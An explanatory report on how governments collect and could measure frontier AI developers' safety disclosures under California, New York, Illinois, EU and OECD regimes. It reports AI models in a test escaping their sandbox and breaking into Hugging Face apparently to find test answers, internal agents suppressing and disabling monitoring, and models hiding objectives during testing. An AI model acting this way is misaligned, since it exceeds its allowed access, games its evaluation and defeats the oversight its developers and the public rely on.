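# Government monitoring of AI developers' safety disclosures over several years: baselines, trends and causal claims

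## What are AI safety disclosures, and why monitor them for several years?

An AI safety disclosure is information about risks, tests, safeguards or incidents that an AI developer gives to the public or to a government. The developers discussed here build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude. Until recently, these companies mostly decided what to publish. Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now require the largest of them to disclose how they manage severe risks, and some of these laws also require public agencies to report every year on what they receive. Monitoring the disclosures over several years means collecting them and scoring them the same way each time to find out whether the companies' behavior changes.

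California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, was the first law of its kind in the United States. It places its heaviest duties on large frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In such an incident, a model might help with a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack without human supervision, or evade its developer's control.

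### Four kinds of disclosure

The text of the law, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online archive entry, provides for four kinds of disclosure.

A frontier AI framework is a published document in which a developer explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. A large frontier developer must publish one and comply with it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, issued in May 2026, covers four categories of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI defines three tiers of capability for every category except manipulation. A model reaches the top cyber tier if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

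Whenever a developer releases a new or substantially changed frontier model, it must publish a transparency report on that model. A large developer must also summarise in the report its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The law allows developers to include all this in a system card, the technical document that AI companies commonly publish at a launch. OpenAI published one for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini and Nolan, *Fortune*, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated the model "critical" for cyber risk, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, a separate internal scheme.

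Developers report critical safety incidents, as the statute defines them, to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The report gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event arose from the developer's own use of the model. The definition is so narrow that theft of a model's weights, the numerical parameters set by training, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury.

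These reports are not public, so the best illustration is an account that OpenAI published though SB 53 did not require it to. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that in July 2026 the company disclosed it had been testing its models' hacking ability, with their safety filters off, in an environment with no direct internet access. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected the environment to the outside, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools, apparently to find the test answers. A state official told legislators in August that the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. AEI's *An OpenAI model escaped its sandbox and broke into another company* reached the same conclusion about the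 Illinois and New York laws.

The last kind is a summary of risks from internal use. Companies run their most advanced models in-house, often before release, and a large frontier developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk this creates, normally every three months. These summaries are also closed to the public, but an event that OpenAI made public suggests what one might contain. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

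### How disclosure might lower risk

Disclosure can make AI models safer only indirectly. A duty to publish must first expose the company to outside scrutiny or prompt its own staff to review what they do. That scrutiny or review must then lead the company to change its practices, and the changes must lower the risk.

There are reasons to expect the chain to hold at least some of the time. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, argue that once safety measures are public and independently verified, companies that fall short of their rivals stand out, so firms compete on safety as well as speed. Disclosure also creates pressure inside a company. SB 53 forbids a large developer to make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its framework, and Forlini puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. That gives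 the company's lawyers a reason to ask its engineers whether the framework describes what the company actually does. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, argued when it published its own framework that companies can no longer quietly abandon their commitments once models become more capable or competition intensifies.

Any link can also fail, and events in 2026 supplied a candidate for each.

The published material may not reveal much. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures; developers must explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk, but they decide the substance. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, later found that OpenAI had assigned no risk tiers under its May framework in the system cards for its next major releases, including GPT-6 Astra, and alleges that this breaks the law. OpenAI told *Fortune* that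 it was confident of its compliance and that the Preparedness Framework, under which it did publish ratings, remained the foundation of its approach. According to the Midas Project, however, the Preparedness Framework does not include an assessment of loss of control. Outsiders reading the system cards therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI assessed that risk against the May framework's tiers and left out the result, or never made the assessment.

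Outsiders may be unable to scrutinize what companies disclose. CalMatters (2025) reported that the public cannot obtain incident reports through records requests, and that even the copies legislators receive may omit whatever companies call trade secrets. When a company grants access voluntarily, it sets the terms. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the Hugging Face attack, but according to Mission Local they could examine only 18 days of activity and agreed not to study how well the company's safeguards had worked.

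A company may also change its documents without changing its practice. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made a similar accusation when he sued OpenAI in November 2026. He alleges that the company's promises about safety were deceptive. He also alleges that it knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found, and pointed to the safeguards it has strengthened since. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. A monitor who had read only the company's published framework could not have decided between the two accounts.

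Finally, developers' safety practices may improve while risk grows. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A developer could double its testing from one year to the next and still release a more dangerous model, so a measure of what developers do cannot also serve as a measure of how safe the public is.

### "Trust but verify"

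A second purpose of disclosure is to give governments evidence for later laws, which it can do even if no company changes its behaviour. This idea recurs throughout the California report, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September 2024, the same month he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill.

Bommasani and colleagues start from a dilemma that an international panel of scientists described. If governments act early, on thin evidence, their rules may be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may be too late to prevent harm. One way to ease the dilemma is to adopt policies that produce evidence, most of which AI companies already hold. They therefore recommend relying on developers' expertise while making sure that others can check the developers' claims.

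History shows why companies' safety claims need checking. Tobacco companies confirmed the harms of smoking in their own research while paying for public statements that stressed doubt, and oil companies modelled global warming accurately while telling the public it was speculative. Bommasani and colleagues argue that a firm which alone knows the risks of its product, and profits from selling it, should not be the only judge of those risks, though they do not attribute the tobacco and oil companies' motives to AI companies. They also found that openness started at a low level. In the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores what major developers disclose, companies averaged 31 per cent for transparency about how they mitigate risks.

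The report treats transparency as a means, not an end, and addresses the worry about "transparency washing", scholars' term for the pursuit of openness that leads to no substantive change. It answers in part that governments need a concrete plan for analysing what companies disclose and basing decisions on it. A multi-year monitoring programme could be one such plan.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, describes SB 53 as an attempt to put this reasoning into law. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies gain power to verify the claims. The months after the Hugging Face attack show how disclosure can influence policy. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that OpenAI asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. CBS News' *California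 attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* also reported a subpoena, an executive order from Newsom and two new state laws on AI safeguards. Because SB 53 had not compelled the disclosure that prompted these responses, the episode is good evidence that policymakers act on information about incidents, but weak evidence that the law provides them with it.

Critics say that SB 53 largely lacks verification. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* rates the law no better than "partial" on any of ten principles of AI governance, and concludes that it "merely provides disclosure of intentions" where verified compliance and demonstrated capabilities are needed. The scores matter less than the argument, since some of the principles, such as the handling of training data, lie outside what SB 53 set out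 to regulate. The argument is slightly too strong, because the law does require large developers to follow their frameworks and forbids them to lie about doing so. But it doesn't require anyone outside the company to check, whereas SB 1047 would have required annual third-party audits. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law at all.

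### Compliance, change and cause

Her remark concerns compliance, which people easily confuse with whether companies changed their behaviour and whether the law caused the change. To assess compliance, a monitor compares what the law demands with what each company did at one point in time. To assess change, the monitor has to measure the same thing in the same way at two or more points. To assess whether the law caused the change, the monitor has to compare what the companies did with what they would have done without the law, which nobody can observe.

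Suppose a street has a speed limit of 35 miles per hour, and the town puts up a sign there that shows drivers their speed. Average speeds were 38, 37 and 36 in the three years before the sign, and 33 in the year after.

The baseline is the measurement that later periods are compared with, here the average of 36 miles per hour in the last year before the sign. The trend is the direction and pace of change, here a fall of one mile per hour each year. The counterfactual is what would have happened without the sign. The town cannot observe it, but if the old trend had continued, the average would have been 35. The causal effect is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual. Speeds fell by three miles per hour to 33, so the best estimate of the sign's effect is a reduction of two. This estimate assumes that nothing else changed. If roadworks began nearby in the same month, the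 sign may have had no effect.

If speeds had instead been rising by one mile per hour a year before the sign went up and then stayed level, comparing the two years would show no change, even though the sign had probably stopped a rise. Disclosure laws could work the same way. Anthropic says that much of its SB 53 framework grew out of practices it had followed for years, so the company could comply without changing much. But KQED reported that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development at certain danger points. If companies were weakening their commitments anyway, a law that held those commitments in place would have had an effect, but a monitor who looked only for improvement would miss it.

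A single annual report can describe one year, but it can't show whether anything has changed or why. The first yearly report on critical safety incidents from California's Office of Emergency Services is due on 1 January 2027. *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, the State of California's official schedule, gives no end date for the series. The law requires the information to be anonymised and aggregated, so the first report will not show which companies filed or which should have filed but did not. It will therefore give only a partial picture of compliance. Checking each company's published framework and transparency reports against the statute gives a better one, but a single year of checks still provides no earlier figure for comparison.

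A second year of figures lets a monitor measure a change from the first, but that change may be due to chance, because only a handful of companies fall under the law and one unusual model launch can shift the total. With several years of figures, a monitor can tell a lasting change from a single odd year and see whether it began before the law, after it, or just after a widely publicised incident.

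## What must governments collect and report under current laws?

California, New York and Illinois have passed nearly identical laws. Their definitions of a large frontier developer, catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident match almost word for word, so a company can reuse most of its paperwork across all three. The laws differ in their deadlines, in what state agencies must report each year, and in whether anyone outside the company checks its documents. None requires an agency to set a baseline, analyse trends or find out whether the law has changed what developers do. The European Union does require an evaluation of its AI law, though a very broad one. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, collects voluntary answers to a questionnaire.

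### California

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to report critical safety incidents and publish a basic transparency report. Its other duties apply only to large developers. The threshold of 10^26 operations includes later training as well as the original run, so a company can cross it by continuing to train an older model. The revenue test is based on the preceding calendar year and includes affiliates, so the group of large developers can change every January.

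A framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. That should leave a dated record of revisions, but the law does not define "material" or require the company to keep earlier versions online.

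Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also file reports through the confidential portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review public ones.

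The summaries of internal-use risk follow a looser timetable. A developer may replace the three-month default with "another reasonable schedule" by writing to the office, and the law does not require the office's consent. One company could therefore file four summaries a year and another only one. The duty covers "any assessment" of internal-use risk, so on a literal reading, a company that made no assessment in a quarter has nothing to send.

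The California Legislature ordered three reports from the state government, all starting by 1 January 2027. The Office of Emergency Services must report yearly on incidents. The Attorney General must report on whistleblower complaints from covered employees, meaning staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer.

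The whistleblower and incident reports give only anonymised totals. All three reports go to the Legislature, and those two also go to the governor. None has to cover the frameworks, transparency reports or internal-use summaries, which make up most of what SB 53 requires companies to produce. Outsiders can read the frameworks and transparency reports but not the internal-use summaries, and the law requires no public account of those summaries, even in aggregate.

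Earlier drafts of California's law would have given monitors more information. The version the State Assembly analysed in July 2025 required annual third-party audits from 2030, but the final law does not. According to a later analysis by the Legislature, amendments also removed risk assessments for internally used models from the public disclosures, made summaries of those assessments confidential, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

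As of early December 2026, the first annual reports were not yet due. The August 2026 copy of California's schedule of agency reports listed no filing on incidents. No official figure yet exists, for any period, on how many incidents developers have reported.

### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to revise it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they bring the act close to California's law and take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, gives the work to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator.

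The framework and transparency-report duties repeat California's almost word for word, but the deadline for incident reports is much shorter. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has. A large developer needs the office's agreement to send internal-use summaries on a schedule other than every three months.

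New York also requires each large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement, naming its owners and contacts, before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes, and risks a penalty of $1,000 a day if it does not file. The office must publish a list of the companies that have filed. California's law does not provide for such a list, so New York's should be the first official public record, from 2027, of which companies accept that they fall under a law of this kind. The list won't identify companies that should have filed but did not.

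From 1 January 2028 the office must produce an annual report for the governor and legislative leaders. Like California's, it will contain anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents the office has reviewed. It must also include any information the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, any changes to the law it recommends, and any developments relevant to the law's purposes. The act contains no whistleblower provisions, so New York will have no counterpart to the California Attorney General's report.

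The office's power to make rules may be the most useful provision for monitoring. The office may consider further reporting or publication requirements if it determines that they would help safety and transparency. For example, it could consider having companies disclose what happened after an incident or send it their frameworks. It could probably also use this power to ask every large developer for the same items each year without a new statute. SB 53 contains no comparable general power.

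### Illinois

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, when large developers must begin filing disclosure statements and renewing them every year. The duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin on 1 January 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) gives 2028 as the date for the whole law, but that date applies only to the framework and the audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets no later date for transparency reports, incident reports or internal-use summaries, so those begin in 2027.

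Each year a large developer must hire a third-party auditor with expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of documents that the company published with redactions, but the company may require the auditor to read them on the premises and take no copies. The auditor then reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material deviations, assesses the company's internal controls and explains the audit method. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report, and send that copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

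The audit covers compliance with the section of the act on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries, but not the separate section on incident reporting. An auditor must therefore check whether a company follows its own plan for identifying and responding to incidents, but need not check whether it reported every incident to the state. The act also does not require auditors to compare a company's compliance with the previous year's, or require different auditors to use the same scoring, so the audits will be better suited to checking data collected elsewhere than to tracking changes over time.

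Illinois also requires large developers to make the risk summaries in their transparency reports machine-readable. The summaries are therefore easier to collect in bulk, but the act does not specify a common set of fields.

The agency's first annual report, due by 1 January 2029, must cover the same four matters as New York's. It could cover two years of incidents, because companies start reporting them in 2027. A reader who compared its total with the one-year total in the second report might then wrongly conclude that incidents had fallen.

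### The European Union and the OECD

The EU's AI Act covers more models. Its strictest duties for general-purpose AI apply to models with "systemic risk", which any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have. That threshold is a tenth of the American one, and there is no revenue test. Companies can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta declined, so it must show compliance in other ways.

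Companies that sign the Code's safety and security chapter must give the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, access to their unredacted frameworks. They must reassess the framework at least once a year and send the office each update, with a log of what changed and why. Before putting a model on the market, a company sends the office a Model Report on the model's risks and safeguards. It generally updates the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. The deadline for a first report on a serious incident ranges from two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

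The AI Office should therefore hold a fuller record than any American state, with every version of a framework and an explanation of each revision. The public may see little of this record, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and EU officials must keep the rest confidential. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying law by demanding information, evaluating models itself, and imposing fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

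The OECD's reporting framework has no legal force. It grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process, in which the G7 countries agreed a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023. Participating organisations answer the same questions about how they identify and manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. The first reports appeared in 2025, and the OECD issued version 2.0 of the framework in May 2026. Shared questions make companies easier to compare than frameworks that each company designs for itself. But companies decide whether to answer, the OECD does not audit their answers, and a new version can change those answers even when companies' practices have stayed the same.

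### The regimes compared

| Regime | What developers send or file | Deadline for incident reports | Periodic official output | What stays confidential | Required baseline, trend analysis or evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force January 2026) | Internal-use summaries, every three months or on the developer's own schedule; incident reports | 15 days | Annual reports on incidents, whistleblower complaints and definitions, from January 2027 | Incident reports, internal-use summaries, whistleblower complaints | None |
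| New York RAISE Act (January 2027) | Internal-use summaries, every three months or on an agreed schedule; incident reports; disclosure statement every two years | 72 hours | Annual report from January 2028; list of large developers | Incident reports, internal-use summaries | None |
| Illinois SB 315 (January 2027; frameworks and audits 2028) | Internal-use summaries, every three months or on an agreed schedule; incident reports; annual disclosure statement; redacted annual audit | 72 hours | Annual report from January 2029; list of large developers | Incident reports, internal-use summaries, whistleblower complaints, unredacted audits | None |
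| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (enforceable from August 2026) | Full frameworks and updates; Model Reports; incident reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Commission review of the whole Act, due by August 2029 and then every four years | Full frameworks, Model Reports and incident reports | Evaluation of the Act as a whole; no baseline for developers' behaviour |
| OECD reporting framework (voluntary, from 2025) | Answers to a questionnaire | None | Published answers | Anything a company leaves out of its answers | None |

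The final column matters most for a programme lasting several years. The closest thing to an evaluation duty in the state laws is in California, where the Department of Technology must assess "recent evidence and developments" every year, but only to decide whether three definitions need updating. New York and Illinois ask for recommended changes to the law, which an agency could base on a study of the law's effects or simply on its own impressions.

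Article 112 of the EU's AI Act goes further by requiring the Commission to evaluate and review the regulation and report to the European Parliament and the Council. But the regulation covers subjects ranging from banned uses of AI to medical devices, and the article doesn't require a baseline measurement of developers' safety practices or a method for separating the Act's effects from other causes. The first of these general reports is due three years after enforcement against general-purpose models began. If by then the Commission has not recorded what companies were doing before enforcement, it will have to reconstruct that information.

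SB 53 opens with a finding that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" is necessary, but the law does little to standardise the reporting it requires. It leaves the substance of the disclosures to developers and does not specify which figures the annual incident report must contain. The Office of Emergency Services could satisfy the law with a table of incidents by type, cause and severity, or perhaps with a few general paragraphs. Neither California nor the other two states forbid their agencies to do more than the law requires. An agency could create a usable series without any change in the law by publishing the same table every year, along with the number of companies covered. With so few companies, however, a detailed table might reveal which ones had filed.

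### California's proposed changes

California may change its rules before its own data series has properly begun. On 18 September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, Governor Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch* (2026), the order told state agencies to recommend whether independent organisations should verify companies' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments, and whether the definition of a critical safety incident should include losses of control like the Hugging Face attack.

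The order also sped up two laws Newsom had signed earlier that month. SB 813 sets up a system for certifying organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors. The state must publish its criteria for the certified organisations by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. Neither law requires developers to use an outside assessor, as CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* notes.

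The resulting recommendations, published in November, are much more ambitious. The state would set minimum safety standards, and independent organisations would test models throughout training and release, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The governor's office uses "baseline standards" to mean requirements that companies would have to meet, not a measurement of how they behave now. State officials could also order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model.

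Several proposals would change what a monitor can measure. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reported that the state would expand incident reporting, cut the deadline for critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they devote to automating AI development. Companies could report that figure in the same unit every year, which is rare among these disclosures. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reported that the independent organisations would give regulators their findings unredacted.

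None of this is binding unless the Legislature acts, and legislators return on 7 December 2026. If they widen the definition of an incident during 2027, California's first annual report may be the only one that uses the original definition throughout. The new definition would probably produce a more informative record, but to compare the two periods, the state would need to keep counting under the original definition as well for a while.

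### Federal proposals and pre-emption

Federal law could also end or reduce the state series. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it is pre-empted, meaning displaced by federal law on the same subject. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Newsom Signs Executive Order to Strengthen AI Safeguards, Clashing with Federal Policy* (2026), a White House order of December 2025 told officials to identify "onerous" state AI laws, including any that might unconstitutionally compel developers to disclose information. The Trump administration has also repeatedly floated a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but Congress could override one, and a court could strike it down.

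The main bills before Congress would instead increase federal oversight of AI. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described three in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026): Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. None would override stronger state laws, and none had passed by early December 2026.

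If federal law fully pre-empted SB 53 in 2028, California would end up with perhaps two annual incident reports. State law would no longer require companies to update their frameworks or to keep the unredacted versions for five years, so the state could lose part of the earlier record as well as later disclosures.

A federal law could change the states' incident counts even if it left the state laws in force. All three states can let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's if the federal rule is at least as strict. In California and Illinois, the federal rule need not require any report to the state. If the companies responsible for three of California's five reported incidents switched to the federal system, the state's count would fall to two the next year even if each company had the same number of incidents. Illinois makes such a switch harder because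 it accepts only a federal system that also requires independent audits. New York avoids the problem by requiring developers that use the federal system to send the state a copy of each incident report at the same time.

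## How can changes in developers' behaviour be measured?

None of the state laws specifies how an agency should measure changes in developers' behaviour, so a monitor has to choose indicators. An indicator is a defined quantity that represents some part of that behaviour and is scored the same way each period. One example is the number of working days between an outside evaluator's first access to a model and the model's release. Two people with the same records should get the same number, whereas "how seriously the company takes testing" is too vague to use as an indicator.

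### Four levels of indicator

Disclosure indicators show whether a company published or filed everything it was required to, and on time. Commitment indicators show how strictly the published text binds the company. Practice indicators cover what the company did, and outcome indicators cover harm.

| Level | Example indicators | Where the data come from |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Share of large frontier developers with a framework online on 31 December; number of SB 53's ten required topics that each framework covers; days between a model's release and its transparency report | Company websites; New York's list of developers, from 2027 |
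| Commitment | Share of commitments that use "will" or "must" rather than "may" or "consider"; share of danger thresholds that include a number; whether the company promises to withhold a model that crosses a threshold | Published frameworks |
| Practice | Working days between an outside evaluator's first access and release; whether the evaluator could test the model with its safety filters off; share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviewed | System cards and evaluators' reports, in part; otherwise surveys, confidential filings and audits |
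| Outcome | Deaths and serious injuries to which a frontier model materially contributed; financial losses from such events; break-ins to outside systems by a developer's own models | Incident reports, court records, victims' accounts |

Disclosure, commitments and practice can change independently. For example, a company could publish its framework on time every year but replace "we will" with "we may", while testing its models exactly as before. Its commitment score would fall, but its disclosure and practice scores would stay the same.

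A monitor can score disclosure and commitment almost entirely from public documents. The exceptions are redacted passages and the confidential summaries of internal-use risk. For example, a monitor can check whether a company published the justification that SB 53 requires for a material change to its framework. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, found no public explanation for the framework revision that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made in June 2026. That revision scores zero on an indicator of published justifications if the changes were material, a term the law does not define.

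Outsiders can see only part of what developers do. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, compiles what companies and evaluators have published about access to models before release, gathered by an AI model with spot checks. METR had a version of GPT-4.5 for seven days in early 2025 and first received GPT-5 four weeks before its release that August. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, and SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, had eight days with GPT-5.5 that spring. The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most systemic risks.

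These figures suggest that testing time has shrunk since GPT-5, and some testers said the same in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). But the figures come from different evaluators running different tests, and only from releases for which someone disclosed a duration. They also use different definitions of testing time. METR's four weeks with GPT-5 run from first access to release, while its evaluation took three weeks. A monitor who used the first measure one year and the second the next would report a 25% fall even if nothing had changed. Early access also does not always lead to a formal assessment. Apollo Research received Claude Opus 4.6 before release but did not provide one because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long.

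Surveys can fill some gaps. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares eight companies on how long evaluators had access, how deep that access was and whether they could publish freely. Its entries for xAI and the Chinese company Z.ai rest on those companies' survey answers, and it found nothing for three others. xAI answered that it had given an evaluator more than five weeks. xAI was then one of four companies that did not return the survey for the institute's next edition, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). An indicator built on those answers would have lost xAI's figure whether or not the company's testing had changed.

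Companies influence even the published evidence about outside testing. The Future of Life Institute records that OpenAI had the final say over which findings went into the GPT-5 system card. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, evaluators may publish more detailed work, subject to a review for confidentiality and accuracy.

Measuring practice properly requires access to records that companies do not publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes this case, noting that most outside assessments still rely on public information and that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the rest. The Illinois audits will provide one way to see such records in 2028, since auditors must receive all materials reasonably necessary for their work, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

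The summaries of internal-use risk that companies send to state agencies could also be used to measure changes in behaviour, if agencies asked for the same items each time. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose items for disclosure, including the share of the company's internal computing that goes to internally deployed models, how long those models work without human steering (seconds, minutes, hours or days), and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. They suggest that companies publish broad summaries and give sensitive details only to regulators or trusted third parties. Several of these items would make good indicators of practice because the answer is a number or a choice from a short list.

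More testing does not prove that a model is safe. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that a model that hides an objective during tests produces the same results as a model with no such objective. They give SB 53 their worst rating for verification because checking its claims about catastrophic risk would require deeper access than independent testers currently have.

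Outcome indicators come closest to what the public cares about, but they are the hardest to use. If there is no catastrophe of the kind a law aims to prevent in the year before the law or the year after, comparing the two years cannot show whether the risk fell. Less serious incidents are more common, but their counts also depend on who looks for them and who must report them.

### Turning text into data

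Most disclosure indicators need only a date or a yes-or-no check. Commitment indicators are harder to measure, because someone has to turn prose into numbers, and careful readers can disagree about what a sentence commits a developer to. Social scientists have a standard procedure for this, called content analysis.

The researcher first chooses a unit of analysis to count, such as a document, a section, a sentence or a single promise. This choice affects the number of changes recorded. If a company deletes a paragraph containing three promises, a researcher counting sections records one change, while one counting promises records three.

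The next step is to write a codebook, a set of rules for classifying each unit. Zhu's codebook, for instance, treats a list introduced by "including" as part of the promise and a list introduced by "for example" as an illustration of it, so dropping an item is a real change only in the first case. Another rule treats "we test" and "we will test" as equally strong. Without it, one coder might record a change from "we will test" to "we test" as a weakening while another recorded no change.

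Two or more coders then apply the codebook to the same material without seeing each other's answers. The simplest check is the percentage of units on which they agree, but this can flatter them, because coders who guessed would also agree some of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, corrects for chance:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement between the coders, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

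Suppose two coders judge whether a company announced each of ten changes to its framework or made it silently. They agree that six were silent and two were announced, and they disagree about the other two. The observed disagreement, Dₒ, is therefore 2/10, or 0.2. Together, the coders made 14 judgements of "silent" and 6 of "announced". The disagreement expected by chance, Dₑ, is the probability that two of these 20 judgements drawn at random differ, which is 2 × (14/20) × (6/19), or about 0.44. Alpha is then 1 − 0.2/0.44, or about 0.55.

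Krippendorff sets 0.667 as the minimum alpha for even tentative conclusions, so these coders fall short although they agreed on 80 per cent of the changes. If they had instead agreed that eight changes were silent and split over the other two, their rate of agreement would have been the same, but alpha would have been about −0.06. When nearly every change gets the same code, two people can agree often without reading closely.

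A high alpha shows that coders are consistent, but they may be consistently wrong. An average can also hide one bad coder, and this risk has grown now that researchers use language models as coders. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes a test in which three models from different companies each coded 55 papers five times. One of them, Alibaba's Qwen, was badly calibrated. The researchers found this only because they compared the coders pair by pair, and a majority vote would have hidden it.

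### A snapshot of twelve frameworks

The most detailed scoring of commitments so far comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the 12 frameworks that companies had published since promising to write them at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. It used 65 weighted criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process.

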